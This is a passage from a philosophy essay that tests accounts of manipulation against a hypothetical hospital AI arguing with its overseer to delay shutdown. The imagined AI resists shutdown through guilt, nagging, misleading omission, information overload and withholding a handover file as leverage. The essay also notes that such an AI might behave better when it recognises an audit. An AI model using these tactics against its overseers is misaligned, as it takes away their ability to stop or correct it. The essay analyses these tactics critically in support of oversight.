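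Robert Noggle (2021) retells one of Rudinow's examples in *Manipulation in Politics*. Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him after a fight with his wife, but the admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith replies that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later he returns with the police, who have talked him down and suggest keeping him overnight. The clinic admits him. Smith manipulates the police by making them believe he is a suicide risk. The admitting officer has already heard the plan, so he isn't deceived, but Smith manipulates him too by leaving him no workable alternative.

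Rudinow then narrowed his definition to deception and playing on a supposed weakness. He decided that pressure is manipulative only if the speaker aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. The restriction is sensible because plenty of pressure is innocent. Just learning from S1 that 40 deliveries are unplanned puts some pressure on the overseer. But it is hard to say what weakness Smith found in the admitting officer. The officer could hardly send away a man the police had just brought down from a water tower, but if that counts as a weakness, then having any responsibility does too.

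The word "supposed" makes the definition useful for judging an AI's conduct. S5 counts as attempted manipulation even if the overseer stopped caring about the outage months ago, because the AI chose the reminder believing she would react to blame. An inspector would need evidence of what the AI supposed about her, but not of how she felt.

### Pressure short of coercion

Other philosophers treat pressure itself as central to manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in their 1986 book on informed consent, consider a patient who needs a drug. His physician could persuade him to take it or coerce him, but there are cases in between. Suppose she makes it clear that she will be upset if he refuses. He is not convinced that the drug is his best course, but he agrees because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with her. Refusing would have been awkward, but not overwhelmingly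 difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King call such cases manipulation.

Joel Feinberg placed manipulation on a spectrum of force that runs from compulsion proper through compulsive pressure, coercion proper and coercive pressure to manipulation, and then to persuasion, enticement and simple requests. He put the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act somewhere around manipulation or persuasion.

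This approach counts open pressure as manipulation, which the hidden-influence account did not. S6 makes continued refusal tiresome, much as the physician makes it awkward, and S7 attaches a penalty to refusal. The pressure in S5 is less obvious, but that is not necessarily a problem here. According to the encyclopedia, most proponents of the approach hold only that pressure is one form of manipulation, and allow for others.

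The amount of pressure is nevertheless a poor guide to whether an act is manipulative. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) imagines a gang member who demands someone's shoes and threatens to beat him up, and a rich man who offers a million dollars for the same shoes for his own amusement. The offer may be much harder to resist than the threat, yet people would normally call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative. Cohen adds that rational persuasion can exert more pressure than manipulation. In the hospital case, the news in S1 may well put more pressure on the overseer than S6, the sixth copy of a message she has already read. A rule limiting how much pressure an AI could exert might therefore stop S1 and allow S6.

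### Acting against one's better judgement

Whether pressure is manipulative may depend on how it works rather than how strong it is. Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, argues that manipulative pressure succeeds only if the target acts akratically, that is, against her own better judgement. His 2025 book develops this into the Mistake Account, on which all manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery, the subject of his earlier account, induces a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind. Pressure induces a faulty choice, often through what Noggle describes as a common human tendency to take a lesser good over a greater one because the lesser is available immediately, as the physician's patient does when he chooses a pleasant end to the appointment.

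The account fits S6 well. The overseer has decided to stop the system at 17:00, and the sixth copy adds nothing to the first. If she gives way without changing her mind about the audit, she has acted against her own judgement. This is true even if the log changes later prove harmless, so we can judge S6 without waiting for the audit. The philosopher Michael Cholbi describes how this could happen: people whose resistance has worn down form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. It would be hard to defend her giving way as a sensible means of getting some peace, because switching the AI off would stop the messages sooner.

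But suppose that on the sixth reading she notices a good point she had missed. She has then changed her mind for a reason, so under the Mistake Account the outcome involves no manipulation. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia, continuing to offer rational arguments to someone who has made clear that they are unwelcome is excessive but probably not manipulative. An AI that sent a new and relevant argument every ten minutes might only be excessive. S6 is worse because the AI repeats the same argument until she gives way, which makes more sense as a way to tire her than to inform her.

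Cohen doubts that successful pressure always involves a mistake. His main counterexample also appears in the philosopher Anne Barnhill's draft paper *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*. Two parents are discussing a family camping trip that one of them doesn't want. The other calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the reluctant parent agrees to go. Cohen adds that this parent correctly judges the trip to be better than disappointing the children. The parent saw exactly what was happening and gave in to the pressure without making a mistake.

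In another of Cohen's cases, someone is wavering between two options only because he finds decisions difficult. His friend can see which one he will choose and that it is clearly better for him by his own standards, but she fears he will miss the chance. She rushes and prods him until, anxious and irritated, he shouts that he will take it. Cohen considers this pressure manipulative, even though it led him to the option his own judgement favoured.

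Noggle might set the camping trip aside, as Barnhill does, by arguing that it manipulates the situation rather than the person. The wavering friend is a more serious problem for him, because the prodding acts directly on the person. This case suggests that akrasia explains why some pressure is objectionable, including the pressure in S6, but doesn't determine in general which pressure is manipulative. The encyclopedia, revised in March 2026, also treats the claim about akrasia as unproven.

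### The price of the handover file

S7 is like the camping trip case, but with a worse motive. The AI changes the overseer's options by withholding the file. She fully understands this, and what she ought to do depends on facts that the case leaves open.

Some of the medicines may be too urgent to wait for six hours of manual planning. If they are, S7 is coercion by the standard of Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, who say that coercion involves incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them.

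If all the medicines can wait, a determined overseer could accept the nuisance of five extra hours of work. Suppose she believes that leaving a suspect system running is worse than the extra work, but postpones the shutdown because she can't bring herself to do that work. She has acted akratically, so S7 is manipulation on the Mistake Account. But suppose the AI asks for a delay of only fifteen minutes, which she reasonably judges to be harmless. Agreeing is then sensible, so she has made no mistake and S7 is not manipulative pressure on this account. It is not coercion either, because she had a reasonable alternative.

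An account that does not flag S7 in this case fails on one of the clearest of the eight statements. Noggle's discussion of Smith offers a solution by distinguishing psychological manipulation, which changes someone's state of mind, from situational manipulation, which changes the circumstances. In one kind of situational manipulation, the change makes it rational for the target to choose what the manipulator wants. That describes S7 when the medicines can wait. S7 is therefore best classified as coercion if refusing would endanger patients and as situational manipulation if it would not.

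The label has some practical use. Cohen observes that people would normally treat the victim's consent as invalid when he hands his shoes to the gang member, but valid when he sells them to the rich man. If the AI got its shutdown postponed by putting patients at risk, the hospital should not treat the postponement as the overseer's decision, and a colleague who could safely stop the system would have good reason to.

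Whether a corrigible AI may send S7 doesn't depend on the label. The clause from Soares and colleagues doesn't mention coercion, but an AI that penalizes the overseer for using the switch fails their first requirement, since it neither tolerates nor assists her attempt to turn it off. Another reason not to permit even mild bargaining of this kind is that the more a hospital relies on an AI, the more the AI can withhold, so the hospital would lose the most by stopping it just where a fault could do the most damage. People keep an off switch partly so that they can act on a suspicion they cannot yet prove, and they will be less willing to do that if the AI makes them lose something each time they use it.

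An AI may still mention the bad consequences of stopping it. Cohen points out that a sentence like "If you do this, I will do that" can be persuasion, manipulation or coercion, depending on how the two parties understand each other's intentions, seriousness and vulnerability. An overseer may have trouble reading an AI's intentions, but she can ask who controls the consequence. "If you stop me now, there will be no handover file" is a warning if the AI has not had time to write the file, but a threat if it has ten minutes to spare and is waiting for her answer before writing it.

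### Three things called weakness

Under Rudinow's final definition, whether S5 and S6 count as manipulation depends on what "weakness" means, since neither has to involve deception. Barnhill defines a weakness as a trait or disposition that makes someone likely to fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in a way that is typically not in her self-interest. People also use the word more loosely, for a vulnerability specific to one person, a bias that nearly everyone shares, or limited time or skill.

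Barnhill illustrates personal vulnerability with two fictional scenes about President George W. Bush. In one, Vice President Dick Cheney gets Bush to approve torture, illegal wiretapping and the invasion of Iraq by flattering his self-image as a man who makes tough decisions. In the other, the political adviser Karl Rove tells Bush that decisions that look tough will help him win re-election. Both advisers know what moves Bush, and both get the same policies approved. Barnhill regards only Cheney as manipulating him, because Cheney plays on an insecurity while Rove appeals to something Bush openly wants.

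S5 is closer to what Cheney does, since the AI chose to mention the outage because the reminder would sting. That the reminder is true doesn't rule out manipulation. Cohen describes someone who flatters a colleague whenever he needs her help, because he knows flattery makes her eager to please. He praises only things he really admires, so he tells her nothing false, but he still manipulates her.

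Barnhill's reference to self-interest works less well for an overseer, who decides on behalf of other people. Suppose the AI truthfully told her that she would probably lose her job if there were a second outage. Barnhill holds that appealing to someone's self-interest is not necessarily manipulation, even if it makes her act too selfishly. But an overseer who keeps a faulty system running to save her job may serve her own interests against those of the patients. For an overseer, a weakness should include anything that makes her likely to judge badly on behalf of the people she is there to protect.

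Shared biases are harder to classify. Barnhill describes a homeowner who bakes cookies before a viewing so that the smell will make buyers more inclined to make an offer, and a baker who puts fresh cookies in an open window to draw in customers. Both use the same common reaction to the smell, but she calls only the first manipulation. A natural explanation is that the smell is a reason to buy a cookie but not a house. If so, a shared tendency becomes a weakness when someone uses it to influence a decision it has no bearing on. Weariness in S6 fits this description. Cohen warns against treating every mental shortcut as a defect. Anyone with limited attention has to focus on whatever stands out, and a customer who takes the salad in front of him during a short lunch break is not choosing badly.

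A limit of time or skill is a different kind of weakness, because the listener may have no bad tendency. The overseer in S8 could be calm, fair-minded and clever, and still be unable to check forty pages by 17:00. Barnhill gives an example of overload in which a member of Congress gives a speech full of obscure programmes and acronyms, then shows a chart with a single red line pointing down and announces that the economy will tank if the bill passes. Barnhill counts this as manipulation, and her definition covers it because it includes altering a situation to create a weakness and then making someone succumb to it. The AI in S8 may do the same, since the overseer had time to read one page and the AI sent her forty.

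But if using such a limit is always manipulation, then so is much honest advice. A patient accepts a cardiologist's recommendation because he can't read the scan himself, and a client signs a contract because her lawyer has read it. If such limits never count as weaknesses, S8 would not count as manipulation, and an AI could overwhelm any overseer by writing more than she can read. Some would say that every human is weak in this sense when facing a sufficiently superior speaker. A workable account has to distinguish S8 from the cardiologist's advice.

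### When using a limit exploits it

One proposed test is whether the speaker tries to exploit the listener's limits. The cardiologist would be happy for the patient to understand the scan, because his advice doesn't depend on the patient's ignorance. Cohen describes the opposite attitude in someone who presents a valid formal proof, expecting his listener to fail to follow it, be too embarrassed to admit this and end up confused. He manipulates the listener even though the proof is valid. Cohen also describes a shrewd beggar who waits until a family has entered an expensive chocolate shop before he approaches the father, who would not have stopped for him in the street a minute earlier. An AI that finished its argument at noon and held it back until ten to five would be choosing its moment in the same way.

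If the AI in S8 wrote forty pages so that the overseer couldn't check them, this criterion identifies what is most objectionable about the case. But a complicated audit might need a long reply, and the overseer, with ten minutes left, would have to guess the AI's motive.

A second criterion is whether the influence would fail without the limit. The legal philosopher Alan Strudler suggested a test of this form for hidden influence. On his test, changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events is manipulation if it works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Adapted to limits, the test is whether the argument would still convince the overseer if she had the time and skill to assess it. The cardiologist's advice would presumably still convince a patient with medical training. S8 would also pass if its argument is sound, but would fail if the argument's persuasiveness depends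 on a bad step on page 31.

The auditors could apply this test by reading the pages at leisure, whereas no one can examine a motive that way. But their result would come too late for the decision. The test also excuses an AI that deliberately gave the overseer too much to read but happened to be right. It would excuse the man with the formal proof too, since a listener who could follow a valid proof would presumably accept it. The test depends on the quality of the argument, and an overseer needs some protection before anyone knows that quality.

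The third criterion is whether the speaker helps the listener overcome the limit. Noggle similarly distinguishes manipulation from innocent non-rational persuasion by whether the speaker is trying to improve or degrade the listener's decision-making situation. A good cardiologist explains the scan in plain words, says how sure he is and doesn't object to a second opinion. In S8 the AI could have put its main claim on one page, named the few log entries the argument depends on and pointed to the step most likely to be wrong. It did none of this, so S8 fails. S1 passes easily because it comes with an offer of a handover file.

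Help can also be manipulative. Cohen's example is Michael, who gives Rachel excellent career advice that he intends to follow himself. He knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his enthusiasm and his own plans to stop her from rejecting the advice. Michael improves her decision by working around a weakness without giving her the chance to notice it. The criterion should therefore require help that the listener can recognise as help and use for herself. A marked-up list of log entries meets that condition, but an argument secretly rewritten to avoid triggering the overseer's habitual suspicions does not, even if it leads her to the right conclusion.

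This third criterion is the most useful for an overseer, because she can see within a minute or two whether a long message comes with a way of checking it. If it doesn't, she can ask for one and learn something from the reply. The criterion needs one restriction when the speaker is an AI facing shutdown. The obvious way to help someone short of time is to give her more of it, but here that means postponing the shutdown, which is what the AI was arguing for. An offer to take her through all forty pages tomorrow morning would be generous from a cardiologist, but it would also keep this AI running. It should count as help from the AI only if she can get the explanation with the system switched off, for example from notes the auditors can use on their own.

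## Manipulation as offering bad reasons, and whether the AI must intend it

Some philosophers think manipulation consists in getting someone to believe, want or feel something without good reason, and that concealment and pressure are side issues. On this view, an AI could manipulate the auditors by giving them an argument it knows to be bad, even if it puts the argument in notes they can use with the system switched off.

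In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) arrived at the best-known version by asking what very different cases have in common. Iago inflames Othello's jealousy. Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting, that he could turn the stones into bread. An adult sulks until his friend gives in. The psychologist B. F. Skinner's students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. None of these requires a lie, but in most of them someone is plainly trying to lead someone else astray.

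Noggle compares belief, desire and emotion to three levers in a person's mind, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to their situation. Desires should match what a person believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to whatever matters most. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's lever away from its ideal setting. Philosophers now call this the trickery account.

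Whether an appeal is manipulative depends on the direction in which the speaker means to move the lever. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves, appeals to emotion without manipulating. This also explains how choosing facts for their effect can be innocent in S1 and objectionable in S5. In S1 the AI mentions the 40 deliveries because they bear on when to stop. S5 is closer to Noggle's story of Jack and Jill, who are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill fears that her employer is planning layoffs, and Jack reminds her of this because he can bully her more easily when she is anxious. If the AI thinks last year's outage has nothing to do with today's decision, it is doing what Jack does. If it thinks the outage followed the same kind of abrupt stop, the reminder could be good advice, although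 an AI with that reason would have had little need to look up how its listener reacts to blame.

S6 fits the account better than one might expect. Noggle describes a couple, Hansel and Gretel, who take turns choosing where to eat. Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. She already knows what he wants, so she learns nothing from the sulking; he is trying to make his preference count for more than they agreed it should. The overseer likewise knows after one message that the AI favours continuing, and five more copies can only make that preference seem more important. S7 falls outside the account. In 1996 Noggle set aside cases in which someone changes the target's circumstances, which he compared to herding cattle rather than riding a horse.

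Claudia Mills had proposed a narrower definition a year earlier. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she says that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", and knows that they are bad. This definition fits messages that make arguments, such as S3 and S8, but not sulking, which offers no reasons. Barnhill's definition is similar but adds a condition about the target's self-interest.

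### Misled by true statements

S3 leaves the overseer with a false belief about the downsides of stopping, though every sentence in it is true. This violates Noggle's ideal for attention, which is that a person should attend to a belief if, and only if, it is true and relevant. The ideal rules out red herrings and also deliberate omissions of relevant facts, as when a charity collects for a good cause without mentioning that most of the money goes on overheads. S3 is also manipulative under Mills's definition, because its argument needs the unstated premise that no file will be available. The AI knows this premise is false, so it is passing off a faulty argument as a sound one.

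Neither verdict depends on what the auditors find, because S3 was an attempt to give the overseer a false picture. In one version of the bypassing view, the verdict did depend on the audit.

A speaker can even manipulate with facts that the listener is glad to have. In another of Noggle's examples, two people are competing for the affection of a third, who hates shop talk at dinner. One of them mentions a new finding in chemistry, knowing that his rival, a chemist, will brood on it aloud for the rest of the meal. The chemist may be grateful for the news, but the speaker mentioned it to distract him from what mattered that evening. Noggle also mentions giving someone so much irrelevant material that she can't concentrate on the rest. Forty pages from the AI at ten to five would have that effect, though on his account it is manipulation only if the AI thought most of them irrelevant.

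### Whose standard makes a reason bad

The word "thought" is important because it makes the speaker's opinion the standard. Noggle admits that nobody has a procedure for determining what is relevant to a decision, and that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. The standard could instead be the truth of the matter or the target's opinion. He chooses the speaker's opinion partly to keep manipulation parallel with lying, since a person lies when she asserts what she doesn't believe, even if it happens to be true. He also argues that a rule against manipulation is of little use if the people it binds can't tell whether they are obeying it, and they can be sure only of what they themselves think would be ideal for the listener.

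Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard, under which whether a reason is bad doesn't depend on what the speaker thinks of it. Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

The two standards give different results in S8. The forty pages contain no statement that the AI believes to be false, but the AI still may not believe the argument, since true statements about log entries can be arranged to suggest a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. If the AI accepts every step and has overlooked a flaw on page 31, it has manipulated nobody by its own standard, because it was trying to show the overseer what it took to be the truth. By the objective standard, it has given her a bad reason. If the AI instead believes that the step on page 31 doesn't follow and expects her not to notice, it has manipulated her by its own standard, even if the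 auditors later find that the step was valid. If the step was valid, the AI has not manipulated her by the objective standard, because the reason it gave her was a good one.

It seems plainly wrong to excuse the second AI because it was lucky. The sincere AI is harder to judge. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who spreads racial fears is not manipulating anyone, though he may be doing something worse. He also accepts that someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying. When the philosopher Gillian Brock raised the case of an advertiser who believes his own advertisements, Noggle kept his view but doubted that there are many such people.

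An AI may be the sincere advertiser that Noggle doubted existed. The same training shapes both what it says and whatever functions as its beliefs. If its developers rewarded it for winning arguments, it could come to accept whatever it argued for, and by its own standard it would never manipulate anybody. Noggle says we can still criticise the racist on other grounds. Overseers could do the same with such an AI, but the corrigibility clause names only manipulation and deception, and a sincere AI would be guilty of neither.

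An objective standard would close this gap, but it would also count every honest mistake as manipulation, and no AI can follow a rule against errors it cannot detect. It seems best to judge the AI's conduct by the speaker's standard and the damage by the objective one, without using the word "manipulation" for both.

The speaker's standard is also hard to apply in practice. Noggle observes that to know whether Smith manipulated Jones into being angry, one would have to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what he expected his words to do. Noggle concludes that societies should rely more on guilt than on blame or punishment to discourage manipulation. Nobody should count on guilt in an AI under audit, but auditors can examine an AI in ways that they can't examine a person.

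In a version of S8 between the two, the AI believes that the audit is mistaken for technical reasons the overseer couldn't follow in ten minutes, so it gives her a simple argument that it considers worthless. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* has a comic example of this kind. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Biden, but Bart trusts only sources that favour Trump, so Kelly appeals to his conviction that anyone associated with donkeys belongs in office. This counts as manipulation on the trickery account, but Klenk is unsure that it is. The overseer has stronger grounds for complaint than Bart, because the auditors would spend the next day checking an argument that had nothing to do with why the AI thought they were wrong.

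### Failing to track reasons

Gorin and Massimo Renzo define manipulation by how it affects a person's response to reasons. On their accounts, it need not leave anything false or unfitting in her mind. Gorin (2018) defines it as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", the fault he had found in Green's campaign. For Renzo (2025), the manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either doesn't do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

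The second possibility matters for S5. Suppose that postponing the shutdown is the right decision because a patient's delivery is in transit, but the overseer postpones it only because she feels guilty about last year. On Renzo's account, the AI has still manipulated her, provided it intended her guilt to make her postpone.

The encyclopedia objects that "reasons" is ambiguous. Reasons can be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, and the account is hard to assess until it specifies which ones a manipulator interferes with. This is less of a problem when the target is an overseer rather than a private person. She holds an office, so the relevant reasons are those that bear on the decision she makes in that role: the patients, the audit and her staff's work, but not her reputation or her wish for some peace.

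Her reasons could still depend on either the facts or her evidence. If the changes in the logs are harmless, the facts favour letting the AI run, while her evidence may favour stopping it. She has to decide before she knows the facts, so her evidence should count. An AI that steered her away from what her evidence supported would then be interfering with her reasons, even if her decision turned out to be right.

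### An AI that does not care whether its argument is good

Suppose the AI in S8 has no opinion about the audit. It drafted many arguments, predicted how the overseer would respond to each, and sent the one most likely to convince her. It isn't trying to lead her astray, because it would convince her of the truth just as readily. On the trickery account, this AI has done nothing manipulative.

Klenk built his account around cases of this type. In one, much like Gorin's case of Green, a politician who cares nothing about the environment wins office by giving voters good arguments for protecting it. The voters accept good arguments for a true conclusion, so she hasn't tried to make them fall short of any ideal. Klenk thinks she still manipulates them, because she chose the arguments for their effectiveness and would have used something else if it had worked better. A persuader wants the listener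 to change her mind because she sees the reasons, while a manipulator wants the change but is careless about whether the method reveals any reasons for it. Klenk compares this carelessness with what Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which differs from lying in that the speaker doesn't care whether what he says is true.

He states the idea as two conditions, and a speaker who violates either one manipulates:

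- If the method had not revealed reasons to the listener, the speaker would have chosen a different method.
- If the speaker chose a method, that method would reveal reasons to the listener.

In S8, the AI violates the first condition if it would have been equally ready to send a fallacy that would have convinced the overseer just as well. In that case it has manipulated her, even if the argument it sent is sound and the audit is mistaken.

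The second condition is less successful. Klenk adds it to deal with a listener like Mr Spock, who can be influenced only by written proofs. Any method that worked on Spock would reveal reasons to him, so the first condition would always be met, even if the speaker were completely indifferent to what the proofs revealed. But a proof also satisfies the second condition. The natural repair is to ask what the speaker would do if flattery also worked on Spock.

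An AI that wanted only the best for the patients would still be manipulating the overseer if it was careless about its method and said whatever would get her to agree. But Klenk doesn't require speakers to be selfless to avoid manipulation. Someone who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine doesn't have to care about the lives of everyone who reads it. Similarly, the AI in S2 can favour its own continuation and still argue fairly.

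A drawback of Klenk's account is that the wording of a message no longer determines whether it is manipulative. If the AI sent S2 only because this overseer finds balance persuasive, S2 is manipulation. Even S1 is manipulation if the AI calculated that a helpful tone would keep it running another day. S1 and S2 can be acceptable under the account if the AI arrived at them as most people would imagine, but not however it arrived at them. A rule based on Klenk's account would therefore have to regulate how the AI selects its messages without blocking useful ones, since it would be foolish to stop an AI from mentioning 40 unplanned deliveries because its motive was poor.

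Such a rule might be easier to enforce on an AI than on a person. Klenk suggests that causal models could test his conditions, since the conditions concern what the speaker would have done in other circumstances. Nobody can rerun the politician's campaign with different voters, but auditors could run an isolated copy of the AI, tell it that the overseer finds a particular fallacy more convincing than the sound argument, and see which one it sends. However, an AI able to recognise the test might behave better in it than when facing a real shutdown.

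### Manipulation without a manipulator

Most of these definitions refer to what the speaker intends. For Noggle, an act is manipulation only if the speaker intends to lead someone astray. Mills's manipulator knows that her reasons are bad. Gorin writes "deliberately", Renzo writes "intentionally", and Hanna, though his standard is objective, still refers to the intentional use of non-rational means. Bělohrad and Whitfield define manipulation partly as concealing an intention, which requires having one. If a language model has no intentions, nothing it says is manipulation on any of these accounts, and the AI would comply with the corrigibility clause even though S3 would mislead the overseer exactly as before.

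Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, approaches the problem from the listener's side. He opens with the film *Ex Machina*, in which the android Ava is confined by her creator. She feigns love for Caleb, a software engineer, who helps her escape, and then she leaves him to die. Klenk separates manipulating from being manipulated. Whether Ava has intentions may determine whether she manipulates, but it doesn't change what has happened to Caleb. Klenk points out that whatever was wrong with Othello's belief about Desdemona would still be wrong with it if Iago turned out to be a cyborg.

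On his proposal, a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" excludes remote causes. In an example from Enoch, a hostage locked in a cellar with a piano comes to love playing it. Her captivity is an injustice and part of how she came to love playing, but that love isn't manipulated.

The proposal works well for S3. The AI owes the hospital a mention of the handover file but leaves it out, and the overseer postpones the shutdown as a result. Her decision is therefore manipulated, regardless of what goes on inside the AI. Applying the proposal to S5 and S8 first requires establishing what she is owed. She may have a right not to have the AI search her record for sore points, and perhaps a right to an argument she can check, but neither is obvious enough to assume.

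Defining manipulation by injustice also brings back Wood's complaint about definitions that already contain a moral verdict, and it covers a wide range of cases. Klenk accepts that certain groups of people are manipulated when underpasses built too low keep them away from a public beach, though most of them would probably say they had been excluded rather than manipulated.

Klenk's carelessness account is also hard to apply to machines, because it is odd to call something careless if it could never care. He once argued that this inability made technology manipulative by its nature. In a note to the 2022 chapter, he is no longer sure, and says it might instead mean that technology can be neither manipulative nor non-manipulative.

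### A definition based on benefit

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) had already defined manipulation by language models without requiring intent. They call a system's communication manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system, for any of three reasons: it bypassed her rational deliberation, she adopted a faulty mental state, or she was under pressure because the system would impose a cost on her for refusing. The three reasons come from the philosophical accounts, but the benefit condition is new. It separates manipulation from error, and Kenton and colleagues think engineers can check it because they often know the objective they trained the system to pursue.

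S7 meets this definition whenever it works, since the AI imposes the cost. That holds even when the overseer sensibly accepts a delay of fifteen minutes, which involves no manipulative pressure under the Mistake Account. S3 meets the definition because the overseer has a false belief about the six hours. S1 and S2 do not meet it if she responds to their content. The definition also includes graphic health warnings and stories with a surprising twist, which Kenton and colleagues concede is a drawback. They defend the breadth on security grounds, because they would rather know about each such influence than miss one.

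Like the strict definition of hidden influence, this definition excludes failed attempts, because it requires the person to respond. It also misses a case specific to shutdown. If an AI with shutdown indifference sent S3 because of some quirk of its training, it would gain nothing from the overseer's decision to postpone, so the message would count as an error. That may describe the AI correctly, but the overseer is as misled as if the AI had stood to benefit.

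Without a benefit condition, though, a definition by effects covers too much. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a Cardiff University blog post about this intention-free approach, describes a man called Daniel in whom another person sets off a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the excitement of an old relationship. The influence bypasses his rational decision-making, but the post denies that the other person has manipulated him. It aims for a revised approach that excludes Daniel's case but still covers algorithms. Requiring that the manipulator benefit is one way to do this, if the other person gained nothing from Daniel's relapse.

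### How training can produce manipulative speech without a plan

The benefit condition makes sense because of how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. Suppose that the hospital AI learned its manner in conversations with staff, and that its score for a message *m* was simply whether they accepted its plan. Training then pushed it towards messages with a high value of

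*P*(agree | *m*),

the probability that the listener agrees after reading *m*. This quantity is the same whether she agrees because the plan is good, because she is tired or because she feels guilty.

Suppose that staff accepted 60% of plans after a plain explanation, and 70% when the message also mentioned one of their past failures. Training would make such reminders more common. If the reminders worked best on people whose records showed they were sensitive to blame, training could also teach the model to use them mainly on those people. The model would send S5 at ten to five even if no person or model had ever decided to exploit the overseer's guilt.

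These figures are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. Kenton and colleagues cite negotiation software from 2017 that learned to deceive by bargaining against itself, though no human designed it to. They warn that any system with an incentive to be convincing may end up deceiving people, since a simple lie is sometimes more convincing than a complicated truth. Penalising manipulative messages during training helps only if the person scoring them isn't manipulated too, so Kenton and colleagues suggest having someone outside the conversation do the scoring.

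### Testing for an intention

Whether such a system intends anything depends on how we define intention. If intention requires conscious thought, nobody can say with confidence that the hospital AI has it. Kenton and colleagues use a less demanding definition, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. On this definition, we can legitimately treat a system as pursuing an objective if doing so predicts its behaviour well, even if nobody can locate the objective inside it.

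Auditors could test S3 for an intention in that sense. They would give copies of the AI many versions of the hospital case. In some, the handover file would make stopping easier, and in others it would make stopping harder, for example because writing it would take all night. If the AI left the file out about equally often in both, the omission would look like a fault. If it mentioned the file only when the file favoured continuing, the effect on the overseer would be the best predictor of what the AI says, which is enough to count as intention for a rule about shutdown speech.

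Applying Noggle's and Mills's accounts also requires knowing what the AI believes, and its behaviour elsewhere is some evidence of that. If the AI argues in S8 that certain log entries are trustworthy but avoids relying on them when it plans deliveries, it probably doesn't accept its own argument. Such evidence is indirect, but people judge each other's sincerity in much the same way.

If an AI has intentions in this thin sense, all the accounts apply to it. If it has none, Noggle's, Mills's, Gorin's and Renzo's do not apply. The definition by Kenton and colleagues still applies, as do Klenk's appeal to injustice and Christian Tarsney's definition, which depends on where the speech leads the listener. Barnhill's also applies as the encyclopedia quotes it, because it mentions only an influence and its effect. Klenk's carelessness account arguably applies too, despite his doubts, because its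 conditions concern which message the system would have sent if a worse argument had worked as well, a question that has an answer even for a system that cannot care about anything.

It also applies to the people who trained the system. Developers who reward a system whenever hospital staff give in, without checking why, have chosen a method of influence for its results, regardless of whether it reveals reasons. They may never have imagined S5, but they were able to care about how the system would win people over and could have rewarded it differently.

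## Judging the speech by where it leads the listener

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes that an AI manipulates a listener when it leads her to a decision she would reject if she had all the facts and enough time to think. By this test, an AI could manipulate the overseer even if it had no intentions and its developers never imagined S5. Tarsney offers the test as part of a standard for AI that is deliberately stricter than the one people apply to each other.

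People forgive a lot of mild deception. A lawyer claims more confidence in a client than she has, and a carmaker advertises its safety award without mentioning that a rival won one from a more credible organisation. Tarsney thinks the harm stays manageable because people expect such behaviour, and because no human is so much cleverer than the rest that he can take it very far. He doubts either protection will hold against AI. An AI can write a different message to each of millions of people, and it may learn to mislead them without breaking any ordinary rule of honesty. People may also come to trust it blindly, as Tarsney trusts his navigation app, which could easily send him past a particular billboard. S3 misleads in the same way as the carmaker's advertisement, but its listener runs hospitals that already depend on the speaker. Tarsney also cites an argument by Owain Evans and colleagues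 that strict rules might be enforceable on AI even where they are not on humans, partly because an AI's right to lie may matter less.

### What the informed overseer would endorse

On Tarsney's definition, a statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the listener's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it does the same to her beliefs. The listener is in semi-ideal conditions if she meets two requirements:

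- She has been presented with all the available information relevant to the question or choice.
- She has had enough time to think, given how difficult it is.

These conditions are deliberately modest. The listener has limited time and only the available information, and she may reason badly or draw the wrong conclusion. Tarsney wants conditions that researchers could put people in, at least approximately, to find out what they choose. A higher standard would require someone to decide what is rational or good, and he fears that an AI held to it would become paternalistic. For example, it might hide the side effects of vaccines so that people reach the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

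To "endorse" a choice here means to advise the real overseer to make it, which may differ from what the informed overseer would have reason to do herself. Someone who already has every relevant fact has no need to look for more, but she may well advise her less informed self to do so. Tarsney compares what the listener chooses after hearing a statement with what she would have done if the speaker had not intervened. The statement is manipulative if it tends to make her choose something that she would regard, from the informed point of view, as worse in her actual circumstances.

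Tarsney uses "available" to mean available to humanity as a whole, as records on the public internet are. The hospital's logs are not public, and the AI may be the only one that knows it could write a handover file in ten minutes. His definition is useful here only if we broaden "available" slightly to include whatever the hospital, the auditors and the AI could show the overseer.

### One verdict for six statements

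If the AI had said nothing, the overseer would have stopped it at 17:00 and had no file. S1 leads her at most to wait ten minutes and get one. She would surely endorse that, so S1 passes.

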